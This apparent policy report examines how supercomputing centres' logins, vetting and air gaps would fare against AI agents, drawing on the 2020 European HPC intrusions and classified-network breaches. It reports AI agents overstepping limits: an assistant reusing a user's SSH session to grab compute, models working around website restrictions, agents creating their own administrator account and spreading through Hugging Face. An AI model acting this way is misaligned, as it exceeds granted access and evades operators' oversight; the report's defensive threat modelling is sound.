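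Supercomputing centres extend this trust further than most organisations. In the draft of NIST's HPC overlay, Guo and colleagues call for MFA when a user first logs in (control IA-2) but allow the user to move between machines inside under the same identity without repeating it. They observe that organisations often set the time before users must log in again (IA-11) to "infinity", since a new prompt could interrupt a long debugging session or a large download. Sessions also stay open longer than in an office before the system ends them (AC-12), partly because a user whose interactive job ends loses their place in the queue.

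To make up for these long sessions, Guo and colleagues suggest a screen lock on the user's own computer. This protects against a person using an unattended desk, but not against software already running on the machine. Inactivity limits have a similar gap. They work because people eventually stop typing, but an agent can issue a command every few minutes all night.

Multi-factor login should still stop most undirected agents that arrive from the open internet, because they cannot read a code off a user's phone. An agent could more plausibly get in through a computer where a user has already logged in. For example, a researcher might have an AI coding assistant on a laptop that also holds a valid SSH key. If the assistant decided that its task needed more processing power, it could connect to the supercomputer without bypassing any security, and the connection would look to the centre like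 a normal login by an approved user.

A directed agent's backers have more options. They can trick a user into revealing a code, or recruit a user, and then hand the open session to the agent. The login forces the backers to involve a person, but it protects nothing afterwards.

Keys that expire do help against both. The agents that broke into Hugging Face began with working credentials they had found on the public internet. A supercomputer key that lasted a day would probably have expired by the time an agent found it.

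### The intrusions of May 2020

Intruders, presumably human, have already used stolen logins to move from one supercomputing centre to another. In 2004 intruders used stolen passwords to move among American research centres, including members of TeraGrid, a network of supercomputers that the National Science Foundation funded. Much the same happened in Europe in 2020.

On Monday 11 May 2020 the University of Edinburgh took ARCHER, then Britain's national supercomputer, offline after what it called an exploitation of the login nodes, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Users could not log in or submit work, but queued jobs kept running, according to Computing's *Supercomputers across Europe compromised by hackers*. Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* lists similar incidents that week at a cluster in Barcelona, the Leibniz centre (LRZ) near Munich,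 the Jülich Research Center, and systems in Dresden, Munich and Switzerland (CSCS). *European supercomputers, victims of cryptojacking* (2020), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, INCIBE, puts the total at nearly a dozen.

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, examined two incidents that may or may not have been connected. According to its analysis, the intruder used stolen SSH credentials to move from one victim to the next and used the processors to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. WeLiveSecurity (2020) reported that there were also victims in China and North America. EGI could not confirm how the intruder had stolen the credentials. *Supercomputers hacked across Europe to mine cryptocurrency* reports that Cado Security, a company that reviewed the malware, believed they came from university members with access to the machines. On 20 May,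 EGI (2020) said it had no evidence of intrusions at its federation's data centres.

Mining may not have been the intruders' only purpose, and no public account establishes what they wanted from ARCHER. The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020) reports that a University of Edinburgh spokesman called reports of mining on ARCHER incorrect and said the university had found no evidence that the incident affected research, client or personal data. James Davenport, who led the response at the University of Bath, also doubted the mining explanation and thought the mining might be camouflage.

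*An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers* (Davenport, 2026) gives the fullest account of how the intrusions spread. Bath had a small machine, Balena, with about 3,000 processor cores and 400 users. Researchers in Britain tend to start on a machine of that size and work up to regional and national ones, and the heaviest users get accounts on as many as they can. Davenport saw strong evidence that the attack had reached Germany before Britain, and thought it had probably entered Britain through ARCHER. It then reached Bath through the account of someone who used machines at more than one centre.

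SSH keys made this easy. A user can leave a private key without a passphrase, and the administrator of the distant machine can't tell. Keys had no expiry date unless a centre imposed one, and NHR@KIT notes that people often used the same pair for years and lost track of where they had installed it. A user's account also tends to record the other machines they visit. Davenport concludes that SSH suited a world in which the enemy was outside the machines, listening to the network, and is no longer suitable now that the enemy may be inside them.

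Passwords and keys were only part of the attack. Another British centre found that the intruder had gained full administrator rights after logging in. Bath put Balena back into service on 22 May without knowing which flaw had allowed this, and according to Davenport the unclassified community still doesn't know.

The intruders of 2020 spread over days, which gave the centres some time to warn each other, but the warnings travelled slowly. Jülich told Cray in Germany, which told Cray's British office, which told the staff of ARCHER, a Cray machine. Bath took Balena offline about 40 hours after a manager there forwarded the first message about ARCHER. The agents at Hugging Face spread within 13 hours, and a group of agents could work on a dozen centres at the same time. If agents repeated the 2020 attacks, they might well finish before the second centre heard about the intrusion at the first.

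### How the centres changed their logins

Edinburgh replaced every password and SSH key on ARCHER. The Flemish centres had found nothing wrong on their own machines, but according to VSC's *Security measures 20 May 2020* (2020), they cancelled every key that users had uploaded before that date and blocked connections from everywhere except university networks and most Belgian internet providers. Users elsewhere had to connect through a VPN or register their network address first. These network restrictions make a stolen key much harder to use from abroad, though they would not affect an agent running on a user's own laptop in Ghent.

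Multi-factor login came more slowly. CSCS (2022) presented its new system to users in December 2022, two and a half years after the intrusion, and LRZ now requires a second factor for SSH (*Two-factor Authentication*). At Karlsruhe, the goal was to prevent logins with stolen credentials (Lingenhöl 2023, *2FA + SSH*). Some American centres had moved earlier. NERSC (2018) was already teaching users to combine a password and an OTP, and it no longer allows the permanent keys that users once installed themselves (*Using sshproxy*).

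With these changes, an intruder could not have moved from one centre to the next using only a copied private key. The changes protect less against an intruder who controls a computer on which a user is already logged in, which is where an AI agent is most likely to start.

### Making the login harder for an agent to borrow

Hardware security keys would close the gap that false login pages exploit. The user plugs in a small device, which signs a challenge that is valid only for that login, so there is no code to type into the wrong page. The device also normally needs a touch, which makes this one of the few login checks that an agent on the user's laptop could not pass alone. NHR@KIT already accepts such keys in place of a one-time password. Government smartcards offer similar protection, but Guo and colleagues accept that centres which use them may need alternatives for outside users. A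 university collaborator abroad, for example, may have no way to get a US government card.

Hardware can also tie a credential to one device. An SSH key in an ordinary file works from any computer with a copy of it. If the private key is locked inside a chip, an intruder has to work through the user's own machine, where the centre has a better chance of noticing the intruder's activity on top of the user's. This would have obstructed the intruders of 2020, but it would make little difference to an agent already on the user's machine.

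Shorter sessions help only if they are shorter than the time an agent needs. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run through Zero Energy took just over five hours. Of the centres in the table that let users reuse a login, only Karlsruhe has a shorter limit than that, and its limit applies only to opening new connections. To interrupt an agent, a centre would have to end open sessions as well as expire keys.

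Centres disagree about how to do this. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues recommend programs such as tmux, which keep a user's work running on the login node after the connection closes, so the centre can cut idle connections without destroying anybody's work. BriCS forbids this use of tmux because the surviving session would extend an authenticated connection indefinitely. It also forbids any attempt to get round the 12-hour limit, "including by AI agents". BriCS's ban on tmux looks better suited to agents, since the process left running could itself be the agent. But an agent might not obey the rules. Anthropic's models have worked around restrictions on real websites to finish ordinary tasks. The BriCS staff's power to end persistent sessions without warning is probably more useful.

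Bristol had the advantage of starting from scratch, and designed its Isambard machines around the four zones in NIST's first HPC guide, SP 800-223. The programme of a workshop held by NIST (2025) lists a talk by Matt Williams of Bristol about doing so. Isambard also uses federated login, in which a user's home institution vouches for them. Users have one fewer password to manage, and a university that closes a departing researcher's account can also cut off their access to the supercomputer. However, the centre depends on how carefully dozens of other institutions check their users.

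The overlay's limit on concurrent sessions (AC-10) covers only interactive sessions, and centres may set it higher than an office would. It would hinder a group of agents that tried to share one stolen account, but it would hinder a single agent much less, because one session is enough to start many programs.

Requiring fresh approval for particular actions comes closest to addressing the problem of who is issuing the commands, because the other measures here check only the login. STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5* gives the text of control IA-11 in NIST's general catalogue, which already suggests asking users to log in again when they change roles or use privileged functions. The draft overlay keeps normal re-authentication for administrators. A restricted centre could extend it to a few actions by ordinary users, such as registering a new key or moving an unusually large amount of controlled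 data off the machine. The request would need to appear on a separate device and describe the action, since an agent could otherwise answer it or disguise its purpose. Requests would also have to be rare, because people who see many each day will approve them without reading them.

### Work that runs while nobody is there

Users have a serious objection to these login checks, which need a person to touch a key or enter a code. A telescope may send data to a supercomputer every night, and a script may collect results at three in the morning, when nobody is there to do either. NERSC (2018) conceded that entering a one-time password each time was unfriendly to scripts. *What Deploying MFA Taught Us About Changing Infrastructure*, a retrospective by NERSC staff, reports that the harder problems were largely social rather than technical. Ignoring the objection may also make a centre less secure,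 if users store their secrets where a script can read them.

NERSC adopted a 24-hour key, which lasts long enough for most scripts that a person starts in the morning. Users who need more time must request a long-term key, and staff review each request.

Karlsruhe has a separate type of key for automated work. These keys need no second factor, which NHR@KIT believes makes them high-value targets, so the centre limits each one to a single command from one network address or a small group of addresses. An administrator has to approve each key, and it expires after a month.

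CSCS gives automated work its own accounts, whose certificates last one minute. A script therefore has to fetch a new certificate for each command, although a session that is already open stays alive, according to CSCS's *Service Accounts*. The script gets its certificates with an API key, so the setup still depends on a secret that lasts much longer. But a stolen certificate is almost useless, and automated access stays separate from anybody's personal account.

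BriCS tells users with long-running work to submit it to the job scheduler. A queued job needs no open login, so this is the simplest solution where it applies, but it doesn't help when data has to arrive from outside during the night.

Karlsruhe's approach restricts an intruder the most, because a stolen key would allow only the one command an administrator had approved. It is practical because an ordinary script does the same thing every night. An AI agent chooses its commands as it goes, so a centre that wants to let an agent log in will need another way to limit it.

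## Vetting of users and export-control checks

Before issuing a token, a centre has to decide whether the applicant should have an account. Vetting is the defence most clearly designed for people. The centre checks a named person's identity, history and nationality, and that person then has something to lose by misusing the account.

### From request to account

Users usually get accounts through a project. A lead researcher describes the work and the data, and the centre decides whether its machine may hold the data and whether the work merits the processing time. The lead researcher then names the people who will take part, and each of them applies for an account and proves their identity. SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of controls, calls for new users to receive security training and agree in writing to the rules of behaviour before they get access.

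Applicants without US citizenship face a longer procedure at US national laboratories. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Unclassified Foreign National Access Program* (2026), an order approved on 31 March, covers them if they want to enter the department's sites or use its information or technology, including remotely. A Japanese chemist at a Texas university who logs in only from there would therefore normally need approval. The request must identify the information or technology the chemist will use, the reason for using it, and which of the department's programmes will benefit. It must also include whether the work touches a "sensitive subject", a category that includes everything under export control. The laboratory checks whether it needs an export licence, and only a US citizen may give the final approval.

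Every foreign applicant gives all their email addresses, telephone numbers, citizenships and passport numbers. Most researchers add a CV that lists every job since the age of 18, with no gaps in the past ten years. People linked to a "country of risk" or a state sponsor of terrorism answer a longer questionnaire, which covers their supervisor's contact details, publications and co-authors, funding, any service in a risk country's military or intelligence agencies, and any close relatives who work for its government.

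AI makes it easy to produce a false CV, but a user's vetting file is harder to invent because much of it refers to other people. A made-up chemist would need a doctoral adviser who can be reached by telephone and co-authors who remember the work. A laboratory that checked references only by email would lose much of this advantage, since an AI agent could write the replies.

Government agencies then search their records for information about the applicant, which the order calls an indices check. The department recommends filing the request 45 days ahead. Applicants from countries of risk must wait for the result. Those from some other sensitive countries may start before the result arrives if they use an open research facility outside the weapons laboratories.

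Each foreign user also has a host, an employee who answers for the user's conduct. Hosts must understand the work well enough to follow what the user is doing, must report anything suspicious, and may not take on more people than they can reasonably supervise. Berkeley Lab, which runs NERSC, sets out these duties for its career employees in *Hosting Foreign National Assignees, Users and Visitors* (2025). It also requires a review before any non-citizen starts work on a sensitive subject.

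Approval does not last indefinitely:

| What the Energy Department's order limits | Time allowed |
|---|---|
| Approval involving a sensitive country, a sensitive subject or a more restricted area | 2 years |
| Any other approval | 4 years |
| Validity of a records check | 2 years |
| Reporting a change of job | 30 days |
| Deciding whether new information about a user should end their access | 30 days, plus 45 if the laboratory suspends access meanwhile |

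These periods suit people, whose jobs and loyalties tend to change over months or years, but they are far too long to help against an agent, which can do its damage within hours. A laboratory can suspend an account immediately, but something other than vetting would have to alert staff to the problem.

### Bans by nationality

The U.S. Code's *Restrictions on access to national security laboratories by foreign visitors* bars citizens of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, and anyone acting for those countries, from the non-public areas of the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons laboratories that support the nuclear weapons programme. Ambrose (2024) reported the ban when it was still part of a defence bill, and it took effect on 15 April 2025. The energy secretary can waive it by certifying to Congress, at least 30 days ahead, that the visit serves national security and will reveal nothing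 classified. US permanent residents are exempt. The statute applies to admitting people to areas of a facility and does not mention remote login, which the Energy Department's order covers through its approval process.

Some members of Congress want to go much further. IANS's *Chinese access to US labs draws Senate scrutiny* (2026) reports figures that Republican senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee took from the department's data. In fiscal year 2025, Chinese nationals made about 1,900 short visits to the national laboratories and held roughly 1,300 long-term research assignments and 2,100 jobs. They used the laboratories' shared research facilities, in person or remotely, more than 5,000 times.

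In response, the senators introduced the GATE Act in March 2025. The text published by the U.S. Congress (2025) covers the same four countries plus Cuba, but does not cover permanent residents. According to Capitol Releases' *Cotton, Lee to Wright* (2026), the Senate bill was stalled in June. A House version followed, and in August Washington Free Beacon's *Congress Moves To Prohibit Foreign Adversaries From Accessing Sensitive US National Labs* (2026) reported that it would apply at all 17 national laboratories. The House draft (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would allow exceptions where officials certify that the benefits outweigh the risks. ExecutiveGov describes a separate House intelligence bill that would withhold intelligence funding from national laboratories unless they restrict access by nationals of designated countries.

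The dispute is partly about what vetting can achieve. Eleven senators argued in January that vetting cannot be enough for Chinese citizens, because Chinese law can force them to help the intelligence services whether or not they want to (New Kerala, *US Senators Demand Ban on Chinese Citizens at National Labs*, 2026). *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (Khawam and Schnabel, 2026), however, argues that at AI companies, vetting by individual risk can protect national security without giving up the best foreign researchers.

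The senators have a point that applies beyond China, since vetting examines a person's past and cannot rule out later misuse of their access, whether by that person or by an AI agent. But a nationality ban is a poor remedy against AI agents. It would reduce the number of people whom a hostile government could press into bringing in a directed agent, but it would not stop an undirected agent on an American user's laptop or a directed agent using an American's stolen login.

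### Deemed exports and AI services

Export law depends on who receives information as well as where it goes. Under the EAR, sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's own country. If an engineer in Ohio shows a controlled turbine design to a colleague who is an Indian citizen, the law treats the design as exported to India, and the engineer's employer may need a licence. The EAR goes by the colleague's most recent citizenship or permanent residency. ITAR is stricter and counts every country where the colleague holds or has held citizenship. US permanent residents are not foreign persons under either set of rules.

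A restricted centre therefore asks applicants about their citizenship before it opens an account, and it may have to ask its own administrators too.

Suppose an approved American user asks an AI service to find a mistake in that turbine design. The centre's records show no access to the file by a foreign person. But the design has gone to a company whose servers may be abroad and whose staff may include foreign nationals. If the servers are abroad, sending the design there is an ordinary export, whatever the user's citizenship.

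The harder case is a service that runs inside the United States. In 2009 the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that administers the EAR, advised that a company selling computing capacity is not the exporter of the data its customers process there. In 2011 it added that such a company does not make a deemed export when its foreign administrators monitor that data. Responsibility therefore stays mainly with the customer. Since 2016 the EAR has exempted data that stays encrypted from sender to recipient, subject to conditions on where it is stored, and ITAR gained a similar exemption in 2020. An AI service will usually not qualify, because it has to decrypt the design to work on it.

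The 2009 and 2011 opinions are about renting computers, and an AI service does more with the data than a rented computer. A model is not a person under either set of rules, so a design that only the model processes has probably not reached a foreign person. It is less clear how the rules apply if a foreign employee of the provider later reads the conversation while looking for abuse, or if the provider trains a new model on it and that model outputs part of the design to a customer overseas. Neither the Bureau of Industry and Security nor the State Department, which administers ITAR, appears to have published a ruling on these cases, so a cautious centre would keep controlled data away from any AI service it has not approved for the purpose.

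An AI intruder also makes it harder to decide whom to blame. If an undirected agent copied controlled files to a server in another country, the data would have left the United States without any person deciding to send it. Criminal penalties for export violations require a wilful act, but civil penalties generally do not, so the user or the centre might still have to pay one. The threat of a penalty gives both a reason to supervise software more closely, but it would not deter the agent.

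### What a clearance adds

Access to classified systems starts with a background investigation. To see Secret Restricted Data, a person needs a Q clearance, the Energy Department's highest. Investigators compare the applicant's account of their life with official records and talk to people who know the applicant. Officials then judge the results against 13 published guidelines, which cover subjects such as loyalty, foreign ties, debts, drug use, criminal conduct and misuse of computers.

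A clearance entitles its holder to a particular file only if they also have a need to know, meaning that their work requires the information. Guo and colleagues observe that research groups sharing a supercomputer may need to know different portions of the data, and that these needs can change during an experiment. Need to know restricts an agent if the machine enforces it through file permissions. It works less well if it depends on a colleague noticing an odd request, because an agent in a user's session would make the request under a name the colleague knows.

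The government used to reinvestigate people with the highest clearances about every five years. It has been replacing this with continuous vetting (also called continuous evaluation), in which automated checks pick up new arrests, debts and other warning signs as they enter the records. Continuous vetting is much better at spotting an employee who has fallen into money trouble. However, it doesn't cover the software employees use, so it would not detect that an employee's AI assistant had begun to exceed its instructions.

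People who break these rules can go to prison. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a person who passes on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States can receive a life sentence.

### The miners of Sarov

Even strict vetting sometimes fails against people, whose motives can be quite ordinary. The nuclear research institute in Sarov, the closed Russian city where the Soviet Union built its first nuclear weapon, has some of the country's most powerful supercomputers, on a network isolated from the internet. In February 2018 the institute announced that employees had tried to use its equipment for personal purposes, "including so-called mining", according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Busts Crypto Miners at Secret Nuclear Weapons Lab*.

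Early reports said the engineers were caught because they tried to put the supercomputer online. Nextgov's *Russian Nuclear Scientists Were Arrested for Using a Supercomputer to Mine Bitcoin* (2018) said they were caught after connecting it to the internet. The Hacker News (2018), citing Russian media reports, said they were still trying to connect it when the centre's security department received an alert. The institute handed them over to the Federal Security Service.

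The affair looked longer and less dramatic in the 2019 court cases. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Scientist Jailed for Mining Bitcoins at Secret Lab* (2019) cites court materials that described mostly night-time activity on unused computers between May and September 2017, with damage of $17,700. Meduza's *Russian nuclear research employee sentenced to three years for mining cryptocurrencies* (2019) adds that the men worked through the institute's local network. The Moscow Times' *Russian Nuclear Engineer Fined for Mining Bitcoin at Top-Secret Lab* (2019) quotes a defence lawyer as saying that they had written special software to avoid detection and had mined some Bitcoin before anyone caught them. These accounts do not make clear how the months of mining fit with the reported internet connection, or when security staff first noticed anything.

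One engineer, Andrei Rybkin, went to a penal colony for three years and three months. Another received a four-year suspended sentence, and the third paid a fine of about $7,000.

All three worked at a nuclear weapons centre, where they had presumably passed strict checks, and they must have known that they risked prison, but they went ahead anyway. If the 2018 reports are right, an alarm on a network connection stopped them, and it would have gone off for an AI agent too. They also used idle machines at night, which an undirected agent short of processing time might look for.

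One case is not much evidence of how often vetting fails. Weapons laboratories employ many thousands of cleared people, and very few are prosecuted for misusing a supercomputer. But laboratories may keep such cases quiet, so the true rate could be much higher than the public record suggests.

### What vetting assumes about the intruder

Vetting is supposed to work by prediction and deterrence. Investigators use a person's past to judge how they will behave, and the person behaves well partly because misconduct could end their career or put them in prison. Both depend on the vetted person being the one who acts.

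The official description of insider threats, by Guo and colleagues, also defines them as coming from people. Guo and colleagues recognise that software can act on a user's authority. They warn that an intruder who took over the job scheduler, which runs with high privileges on users' behalf, could gain those privileges. But they treat such a program as something an intruder could exploit, and do not consider that a program might itself be the insider.

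In its general catalogue, NIST asks organisations to teach staff the signs of an insider threat, such as long-lasting job dissatisfaction, unexplained money, bullying and violence at work. An AI agent would show none of these. It might try to reach information that the job does not require, which is also on the list, but colleagues would see that only in the computer's logs.

A directed agent that uses a stolen account receives the trust given to its owner, whom the centre may have spent months vetting. An undirected agent on a user's own laptop receives the same trust without anyone stealing anything. Vetting can slow detection in such cases if staff give a long-standing, fully cleared user the benefit of the doubt.

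Deterrence is no more effective. An undirected agent has no job or freedom to lose, and a directed agent's backers may be foreign government officials beyond the reach of prosecution.

Vetting users can help against an AI agent because agents need a way in, and people often provide it. It reduces the number of users who would knowingly bring an agent into a centre, let it use their session or carry data out for it. This matters most at a classified site, where an outside agent has no network route and its backers would probably need an accomplice.

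A rough calculation shows both the strength of this reply and its limit. Suppose that a centre has 1,000 users, and that without vetting each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of deliberately helping an intruder. The chance that at least one of them does so in a given year is

1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095,

or nearly 10 per cent. If vetting makes each user ten times less likely to help, the figure drops to about 1 per cent, which is a large gain for the centre. Now suppose that each user also has a 1 in 100 chance per year of letting an agent in by accident, for example by running a careless AI assistant on a logged-in laptop. The chance of at least one accident is above 99.9 per cent. Vetting barely changes that, because honest and loyal people install such assistants too. The inputs are invented, but the contrast holds for any large centre where accidents are much more common than betrayal.

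Vetting therefore helps much more against directed agents than against undirected ones. At an unclassified centre, where users log in from their own computers, accidents are probably the greater worry.

### Making people answer for automated work

One remedy is to make a named person responsible for all automated activity. A centre can already trace a job to an account, but the account's owner may not know what their software is doing. Centres could adapt the Energy Department's existing rules for hosts. An AI agent's host would have to understand the agent's work, report anything suspicious, and supervise no more agents than one person reasonably can. Each agent's approval would name the data it may use and expire after a set period.

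The limit on numbers would matter most in practice. One researcher can start hundreds of agents in an afternoon, and nobody can follow what they are all doing. A limit would make some researchers considerably less productive, but it would also give the centre someone to contact when an agent did something strange, and that person's career would be at stake. None of this would restrain an undeclared agent, but a list of the legitimate agents would give staff more reason to question other automated activity.

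Centres could also compare their live accounts with their vetting records every night. If an agent created an administrator account for itself, as OpenAI's agents did in July, the account would not match any applicant, host or project, and the comparison would expose it. The vetting records would have to be kept on a separate system that an intruder in control of the supercomputer could not reach.

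Requiring two authorised people to approve the most dangerous commands before the system carries them out would help. NIST's general catalogue includes this control as "dual authorization", but even NIST's high baseline omits it, so centres that follow the baselines need not use it. A restricted centre could require it for creating an administrator account, opening a project's controlled data to a new user, or sending a large amount of that data off the machine. An agent in one user's session could then request these actions but could not complete them alone.

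When a request needs approval from two people, the second person has to actually check it. Two members of the same research group may approve each other's requests out of habit, and an agent can write a plausible reason for almost anything. A group of agents might also control two accounts at once, so both people should confirm with a hardware key, on a separate device that shows what the system will actually do.

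The main objection to requiring a colleague's approval is delay. A scientist who needs approval at three in the morning will lose hours of work, and a small centre may have only two administrators, one of whom may be away. The delay is clearly too great for ordinary jobs, but it seems reasonable for actions that a user takes a few times a year and that a centre cannot undo, such as releasing export-controlled data.

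## Air gaps and transfers between classified and open networks

An AI assistant on a researcher's laptop could reach an unclassified supercomputer through a connection the researcher had already opened. An air gap separates a classified supercomputer from the internet and every other less trusted network, so an outside agent cannot connect to it, even with a valid password and a current one-time code.

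### How classified machines stay isolated

A classified supercomputer is physically isolated, starting with the building. The machine and the terminals used to reach it are in a guarded area, where staff leave their phones outside and anyone without a clearance needs an escort. The machine has its own cables, login nodes and storage, and cleared administrators run it.

Many classified machines belong to a network, although the term "air-gapped" can suggest a machine that stands alone. The weapons laboratories design warheads and plants elsewhere make the parts, so they have to exchange secret drawings and data. Nextgov's *Nuclear agency debuts highly secure network* (2008) describes the Enterprise Secure Network, a $60 million system that NNSA switched on for this purpose after eight years of development. The network was based in Nevada and covered all of the agency's facilities, according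 to NNSA (2008). The Department of Energy Inspector General's audit, *Management of the National Nuclear Security Administration's Classified Enterprise Secure Network Project* (2009), notes that NNSA intended it as the main network for sharing classified information within the agency. In *The NNSA Enterprise Secure Network*, Brown (2011), a senior engineer at Sandia, listed new sites and gateways to other networks among the planned additions.

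Data on such a network may travel hundreds of kilometres over ordinary commercial cables. A device at each site encrypts all data before it leaves the building, and the device at the receiving site discards any traffic not encrypted with the right key. An agent that tapped the cable could not read the data or insert its own commands. But the devices do not check what they encrypt, so if an intruder were already inside one site, its traffic to the other sites would be encrypted and accepted like any other. The security of an isolated supercomputer therefore depends partly on the security of every other site that can reach it.

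### Moving data across the gap

Staff often call the classified network the "high side" and a less trusted one the "low side". Cross-domain transfer is the controlled movement of data between them, using inspected media or dedicated equipment.

For an occasional transfer, an authorised person copies the files from the open network to a disc, scans them for malware, carries the disc to the classified network and loads it there. Many sites use discs that can be written only once, so that no one can accidentally bring secret data back on them.

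Moving a steady flow of data, such as weather observations, into a classified network requires equipment such as a data diode. The diode has a transmitter on the open network and a receiver on the classified network, joined by an optical fibre. The receiver cannot send light back, so no data can return through the diode. This also means the sender gets no confirmation that its data arrived, so the equipment usually adds spare data that the receiver can use to repair errors. For traffic from the classified network to the open one, sites use a guard, a computer that accepts only files in an expected format, searches them for classification labels and forbidden words, and may pass them to a human reviewer.

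A data diode works as well against software as against a person. An agent on the low side could at most send something through. It would get no reply, so it could not explore the network on the other side or find out whether an attempt had worked.

The rules behind these transfers come from the 1970s, and their main purpose is secrecy. In the model that David Bell and Leonard LaPadula developed for the US Air Force, every user u and file f has a secrecy level L:

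u may read f only if L(u) ≥ L(f)

u may write to f only if L(f) ≥ L(u)

A person cleared for Secret cannot open a Top Secret file, and also cannot copy a Secret file into an unclassified folder. Information can only move up. Kenneth Biba turned the rules around to protect the trustworthiness of data. If I is the level of integrity, meaning how far one can rely on something, then:

u may read f only if I(f) ≥ I(u)

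u may write to f only if I(u) ≥ I(f)

Biba's rules forbid a program from taking in anything less reliable than itself. A classified supercomputer can follow the secrecy rules closely but would be very hard to run under Biba's, because most of its software comes from companies and volunteers on the unclassified side. Enforcing secrecy more strictly than reliability was a tolerable compromise while the main worry was a spy taking documents out, but it looks worse if the main worry is a program getting in.

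### What still has to cross

Even the most isolated centre must regularly bring in material from outside to remain useful. It checks each kind of material, but each check misses different problems.

| What crosses | Usual check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Software updates | The supplier's digital signature and a malware scan | Malicious code that the supplier signed without knowing it |
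| Scientific and engineering data | A format check and a malware scan | False values in a valid file |
| AI model files | A checksum (a digital fingerprint) and a malware scan | Behaviour that somebody trained into the model |
| Hardware and its built-in software | Approved suppliers and inspection on delivery | Changes that somebody made before delivery |
| People | Clearances and searches | A trusted person's mistake or betrayal |
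| Results on the way out | A review for classified content | Secrets in a form that the reviewer does not recognise |

Updates are the most frequent of these, and a recent failure shows how much classified networks depend on them. On 17 November 2026, an internal system that National Security Agency (NSA) employees use to share classified information went down during what the agency called scheduled routine maintenance, according to ABC News' *National intelligence director says no signs of cyberattack amid tech outage concerns* (2026). Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, attributed the outage to patching, the repair of known software flaws. The software was PHP, a common programming language for websites. *NSA continues response to interruptions in classified internal network* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the agency staggered its employees' arrivals because logging in strained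 the network most. A source told Matishak that classified national security work continued unimpeded. By 20 November the network appeared to be working again, according to *Outage of NSA’s classified communications network appears fixed, people familiar say* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

A classified network at one of the world's most secretive agencies uses the same web software as millions of public sites and needs the same patches. Clayton and Senator Mark Warner, vice-chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, both said publicly that AI was finding flaws faster and adding to the pressure to patch. Nobody has said whether AI found this flaw. Every patch is code from outside, and more frequent patches leave less time to examine each one.

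People can also defeat an air gap by doing classified work on an unapproved computer, because the air gap around the approved machine doesn't protect copies of the data elsewhere. The Department of Energy's *Notice of Intent to Investigate, Mission Support and Test Services, LLC* (2025) concerns the processing of classified information on unapproved systems at the Nevada National Security Sites' laboratory in Santa Barbara.

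### Infections that reached isolated networks

In 2008 malware spread through both unclassified and classified networks of US Central Command, which runs American military operations in the Middle East. William Lynn, then deputy defence secretary, disclosed two years later that the infection had started with a flash drive inserted into a military laptop. The Pentagon banned flash drives for a time and spent many months cleaning its networks. No public account establishes that any secrets left those networks.

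Stuxnet, which security researchers discovered in 2010, damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, whose control systems had no connection to the internet. It travelled on removable media and probably came in through contractors. Most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, neither of which has confirmed this. Nobody could control Stuxnet once it was inside, so its makers had to build in everything it would need, including a detailed description of the equipment it should attack. It also spread to many thousands of other computers, where it did little, and that spread led to its discovery.

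In both cases, people carried something in, mostly without knowing it. Academic researchers have also shown that a computer with no network connection can leak data through physical side effects of its operation, though usually slowly, over short distances, and only with malicious software already on it.

### The SharePoint intrusion at the nuclear weapons agency

More often, intruders get into the open side of a secretive organisation and the public hears that the classified side was unaffected. In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on customers' own servers. They hit hundreds of organisations, including NNSA. *Chinese hackers breach NNSA software, Microsoft says* (Salem, 2025) reports that Microsoft identified three Chinese groups that had been using the flaws since as early as 7 July.

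Cyber Daily's *Hackers breach US nuclear weapons agency in Microsoft SharePoint exploitation* (2025) reports that Ben Dietderich, the Energy Department's press secretary, confirmed the breach. The department said it was "minimally impacted" because of its own security systems and its wide use of Microsoft's cloud service, which the flaws did not affect. It said the attackers had reached a very small number of systems. The statement, as news outlets quoted it, did not mention classified networks, but Bloomberg Law's *Nuclear Weapons Agency Breached in Microsoft SharePoint Hack* (2025) cites an unnamed person as saying that no sensitive or classified information was known to have been lost.

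Slashdot's later report, *Foreign Hackers Breached a US Nuclear Weapons Plant Via SharePoint Flaws*, quotes the trade magazine CSO Online and places the breach at the Kansas City National Security Campus, which makes roughly 80 per cent of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. It dates the breach to August but says federal responders were on site by early August, so it is unclear when the intruders got in. It is also unclear whether they were Chinese state hackers or Russian criminals. There is no evidence that they stole classified data, according to The National CIO Review's *U.S. Nuclear Supply Chain Exposed in Cyberattack on Key Facility*, although unclassified specifications can also reveal a good deal about how the weapons are made.

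*U.S. nuclear weapons agency hacked by suspected Russians* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2020) reported that the agency was among the victims of a suspected Russian campaign in December 2020. The Energy Department said then that the malware had reached only its business networks. *CIA hit by breach of open-source intelligence systems* (Carter, 2026) reported that in November 2026 intruders breached a network that the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence use to collect open-source intelligence, again without a classified leak.

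The pattern is some evidence that air gaps work. A classified server might have had the same SharePoint flaw as an open one, but an attacker on the internet could not have exploited it. Still, nobody has shown that these intruders tried to reach the classified side, and a government that discovered a breach there would have strong reasons to keep it secret.

### The Mythos test and the dispute over it

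On 11 June 2026 Warner told a Senate Banking Committee hearing that Anthropic's Mythos model "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours rather than weeks. Warner attributed the claim to General Joshua Rudd, who heads both the NSA and the military's Cyber Command.

Warner made the remark while arguing for compulsory testing of advanced models before release. It drew little attention until *The Economist* quoted it, and social media users then turned it into a story that AI had hacked the NSA. Straight Arrow News' *No, the NSA wasn’t hacked by AI. Here’s what actually happened* reports that Shashank Joshi, who wrote the *Economist* article, said it would be a mistake to read the quotation literally and that the result surely depended on other tools and "very particular conditions".

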